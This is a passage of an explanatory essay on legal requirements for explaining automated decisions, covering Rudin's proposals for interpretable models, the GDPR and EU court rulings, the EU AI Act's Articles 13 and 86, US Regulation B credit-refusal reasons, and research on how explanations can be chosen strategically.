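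The law would also have to define "equally accurate". Suppose a bank tests an ensemble and a point score on 2,000 past applicants, and the two disagree about 200 of them. If neither is really better, their measured accuracy will differ by at most 1.4 percentage points in 19 tests out of 20. If the bank has to show a larger difference than that to use its ensemble, an ensemble that is really one point more accurate will fail the test about seven times in ten. With 200,000 applicants and the same rate of disagreement, the margin shrinks to 0.14 points, and the bank could justify its ensemble by an advantage that hardly any applicant would notice. The rule would have to state the smallest difference that justifies a black box, which should probably be lower for donated kidneys than for loans.

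The weaker proposal avoids this last problem because the bank would report both results and their margin of error, and nobody would have to declare the results equal. It still depends on the bank making an honest search for an interpretable model.

### The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person explicitly consents to. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

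Rudin objected that the GDPR requires only an explanation, and that it was unclear whether this had to be accurate, complete or faithful. Lawyers disagreed about whether a right to an explanation existed, because the word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's introductory recitals, which are not binding in the way its articles are.

The Court of Justice of the European Union answered some of these questions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her showed a very good credit standing. The firm told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An expert for the Vienna court thought she should receive the data used, the formula, the value assigned to each factor and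 the ranges of data that earn the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check the explanation.

The EU Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, and the company couldn't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. But the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

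That last point leaves room for counterfactual explanations of black boxes. The bank in the first section could run its ensemble on the applicant's record with her balances at 55 percent of her limit instead of 65. If the ensemble approved that record, the bank could truthfully tell her so. A surrogate tree would be riskier, because it may use inputs that the ensemble ignores and so misdescribe what the bank "actually applied". SHAP values come from the real model, but they don't show whether a different record would have been approved. The judges didn't discuss any of these methods, so this is only a reading of their wording. Using an interpretable model wouldn't automatically meet the requirement either. Sending her a five-item point score probably would, but sending her 23 unexplained curves might not.

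The judgment does less to help people check an explanation. The Vienna court had asked whether the woman must receive enough information to tell whether the explanation was true. The Court of Justice of the European Union didn't adopt the expert's list and pointed out that a separate part of Article 15 lets her check her personal data. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see. The Court found an Austrian rule that normally denied access in such cases incompatible with the GDPR. An independent body can therefore examine the formula, whereas in the Loomis case even the sentencing judge didn't know the weights.

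Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't normally cover a doctor who considers a risk score and then makes her own decision. But in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on that score. So the rule can still apply when an employee of the lender approves the result.

### The AI Act

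The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough that deployers, the organisations that use them, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. This mainly helps a deployer such as a bank, rather than the borrower. The provider must describe the system's accuracy and limits and, where applicable, supply information that helps to explain its output.

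In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) analysed a draft of Article 13 of the EU AI Act whose central requirement was much the same as the final version's. They concluded that the draft arguably created no duty to explain a model in the computer scientist's sense. A requirement that people be able to trace how the input led to the output would have excluded black boxes from high-risk uses. The final Article 13 doesn't impose that requirement, so a company could probably comply by providing a black box with good documentation and a post-hoc tool whose limits the company disclosed.

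Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask a deployer to explain a decision it made using the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way she believes harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and it must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions in which a human takes a real part. A bank could use a post-hoc explanation to identify the main elements, but it would also have to explain how its loan officer used the prediction. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

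The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but Article 86 still applies from the general date of August 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists that date alongside the new ones.

| Provision | Systems | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit assessment, hiring and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
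| Article 13 | AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 13 | Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Article 86 | Most uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 |

The date for Article 86 is misleading because the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems don't apply to Annex III until December 2027. The Act also exempts systems already in service by then, unless their design later changes significantly or they are intended for public authorities. A borrower refused by a bank today therefore probably can't rely on Article 86. A bank that installs a black box in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design might avoid both articles indefinitely, although the GDPR would still apply. Article 86 also doesn't cover medical devices that are high-risk only under the product rules,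 so it gives a patient no right to an explanation of how such a device analysed her scan.

The Act comes closest to Rudin's weaker proposal in its technical documentation rules, which require providers to record their main design choices and the reasons for them. A regulator could ask why a provider hadn't chosen an interpretable model, but the Act doesn't explicitly require the provider to test one.

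### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

An American lender that refuses an applicant must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them, whether a person or a program made the decision. This requirement comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Telling her that she didn't reach the lender's passing score isn't enough. The official commentary requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

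The commentary allows several ways of choosing the reasons. For example, a lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. In this invented example, more points are better.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of credit limit | 15 | 30 | 35 |
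| Length of credit history | 12 | 25 | 40 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, the rejected applicant falls short by 15 points on credit use and 13 on history, so credit use is the main reason for her rejection. Compared with all applicants, she falls short by 20 points on credit use and 28 on history, so history is the main reason. The law allows either answer, even though the scorecard is completely readable.

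SHAP makes the same kind of comparison with an average, so a lender can plausibly use it to choose reasons for a black box's refusals. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, warned in a 2022 circular that lenders couldn't use an algorithm too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons. It added that lenders who relied on post-hoc methods had to be able to validate the approximations, which might be impossible with less interpretable models. The circular was only guidance, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the regulation. In principle, then, American lenders already can't lawfully base credit decisions on a black box that nobody can explain accurately, but they may use one they can explain accurately even if a point score would predict just as well.

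### When the explainer has something to lose

Bordt and colleagues argue that accuracy isn't enough when the person explaining and the person affected want different things. A hospital and the company building its diagnostic tool both want useful explanations. A bank, however, has a reason to choose an explanation that is hard to contest, because a refused applicant may use it to challenge the refusal.

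A bank can choose among many explanations for the same decision. On German credit records with 20 facts about each person, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual. A bank could truthfully give a woman an explanation that involves her savings and leave out one that involves her sex. It could also choose the explanation method, its settings and the people with whom SHAP compares her.

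Choosing a different model can also change the explanation. On diabetes records, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94 percent of predictions, but their SHAP values could differ even when they made the same prediction for a patient. None of these choices requires deliberate deception of the kind researchers used when they built programs to fool LIME and SHAP, and a court would struggle to show that any of them was unreasonable.

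Günther and colleagues add that even an honest explanation can be uninformative if the recipient doesn't know that the model is simple. They suggest supplementing explanations with facts about the model's complexity. Lawmakers could require this, but none of the rules above explicitly does.

Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism does not apply to interpretable models, though they knew of no research that had tested such models in settings with opposing parties. The three loan models in the first section suggest one weakness. All three refused the applicant, but for different reasons, so a bank could adopt the model whose reasons were least embarrassing. However, the bank would have to choose one model for all applicants in advance, which leaves it less freedom than picking a new explanation for each complaint.

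### Testing the model instead

A regulator must be able to query a bank's model to check whether the bank's explanations match it. Bordt and colleagues point out that she can then ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly. She could submit pairs of records that differ only in sex, or compare error rates between groups on data she chooses. Bordt and colleagues caution that researchers don't yet know which legal questions such queries can settle. Access to the code and training data would allow stronger tests, but a regulator may lack the staff and money for them. The blinded audit of stroke models is encouraging because queries alone were enough to find nearly all the planted flaws.

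Testing also catches faults that a rule requiring interpretable models would miss. An interpretable model can be inaccurate, discriminatory or, like EuroSCORE, out of date.

A mandate could also keep useful systems off the market. Rudin concedes that her stronger proposal, if applied too broadly, could lead companies to do less work in areas where machine learning might benefit society. Bordt and colleagues warn that excluding black boxes from high-risk medicine might unduly hinder innovation. A company might not invest in a diagnostic neural network if it could become unlawful when someone else found an equally accurate interpretable model. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by letting approved systems stay in use for a fixed period. Nobody in this debate has measured how many useful products a mandate would deter.

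But tests of a whole model don't explain individual decisions. Even if a bank's model predicts well and treats men and women alike, an applicant with a mistake in her file needs to know which entry led to her refusal. Audits therefore can't replace the rights in the GDPR or Regulation B. Audits would fit well with Rudin's weaker proposal, because a bank that already has to test its black box could run the same tests on a point score and an additive model. The computing would usually be quick for a table of loan records, though an expert can take much longer to build a good interpretable model. A regulator could start with areas where accurate interpretable models already exist, such as predicting re-arrest, and require a justification for any black box that doesn't clearly outperform them.
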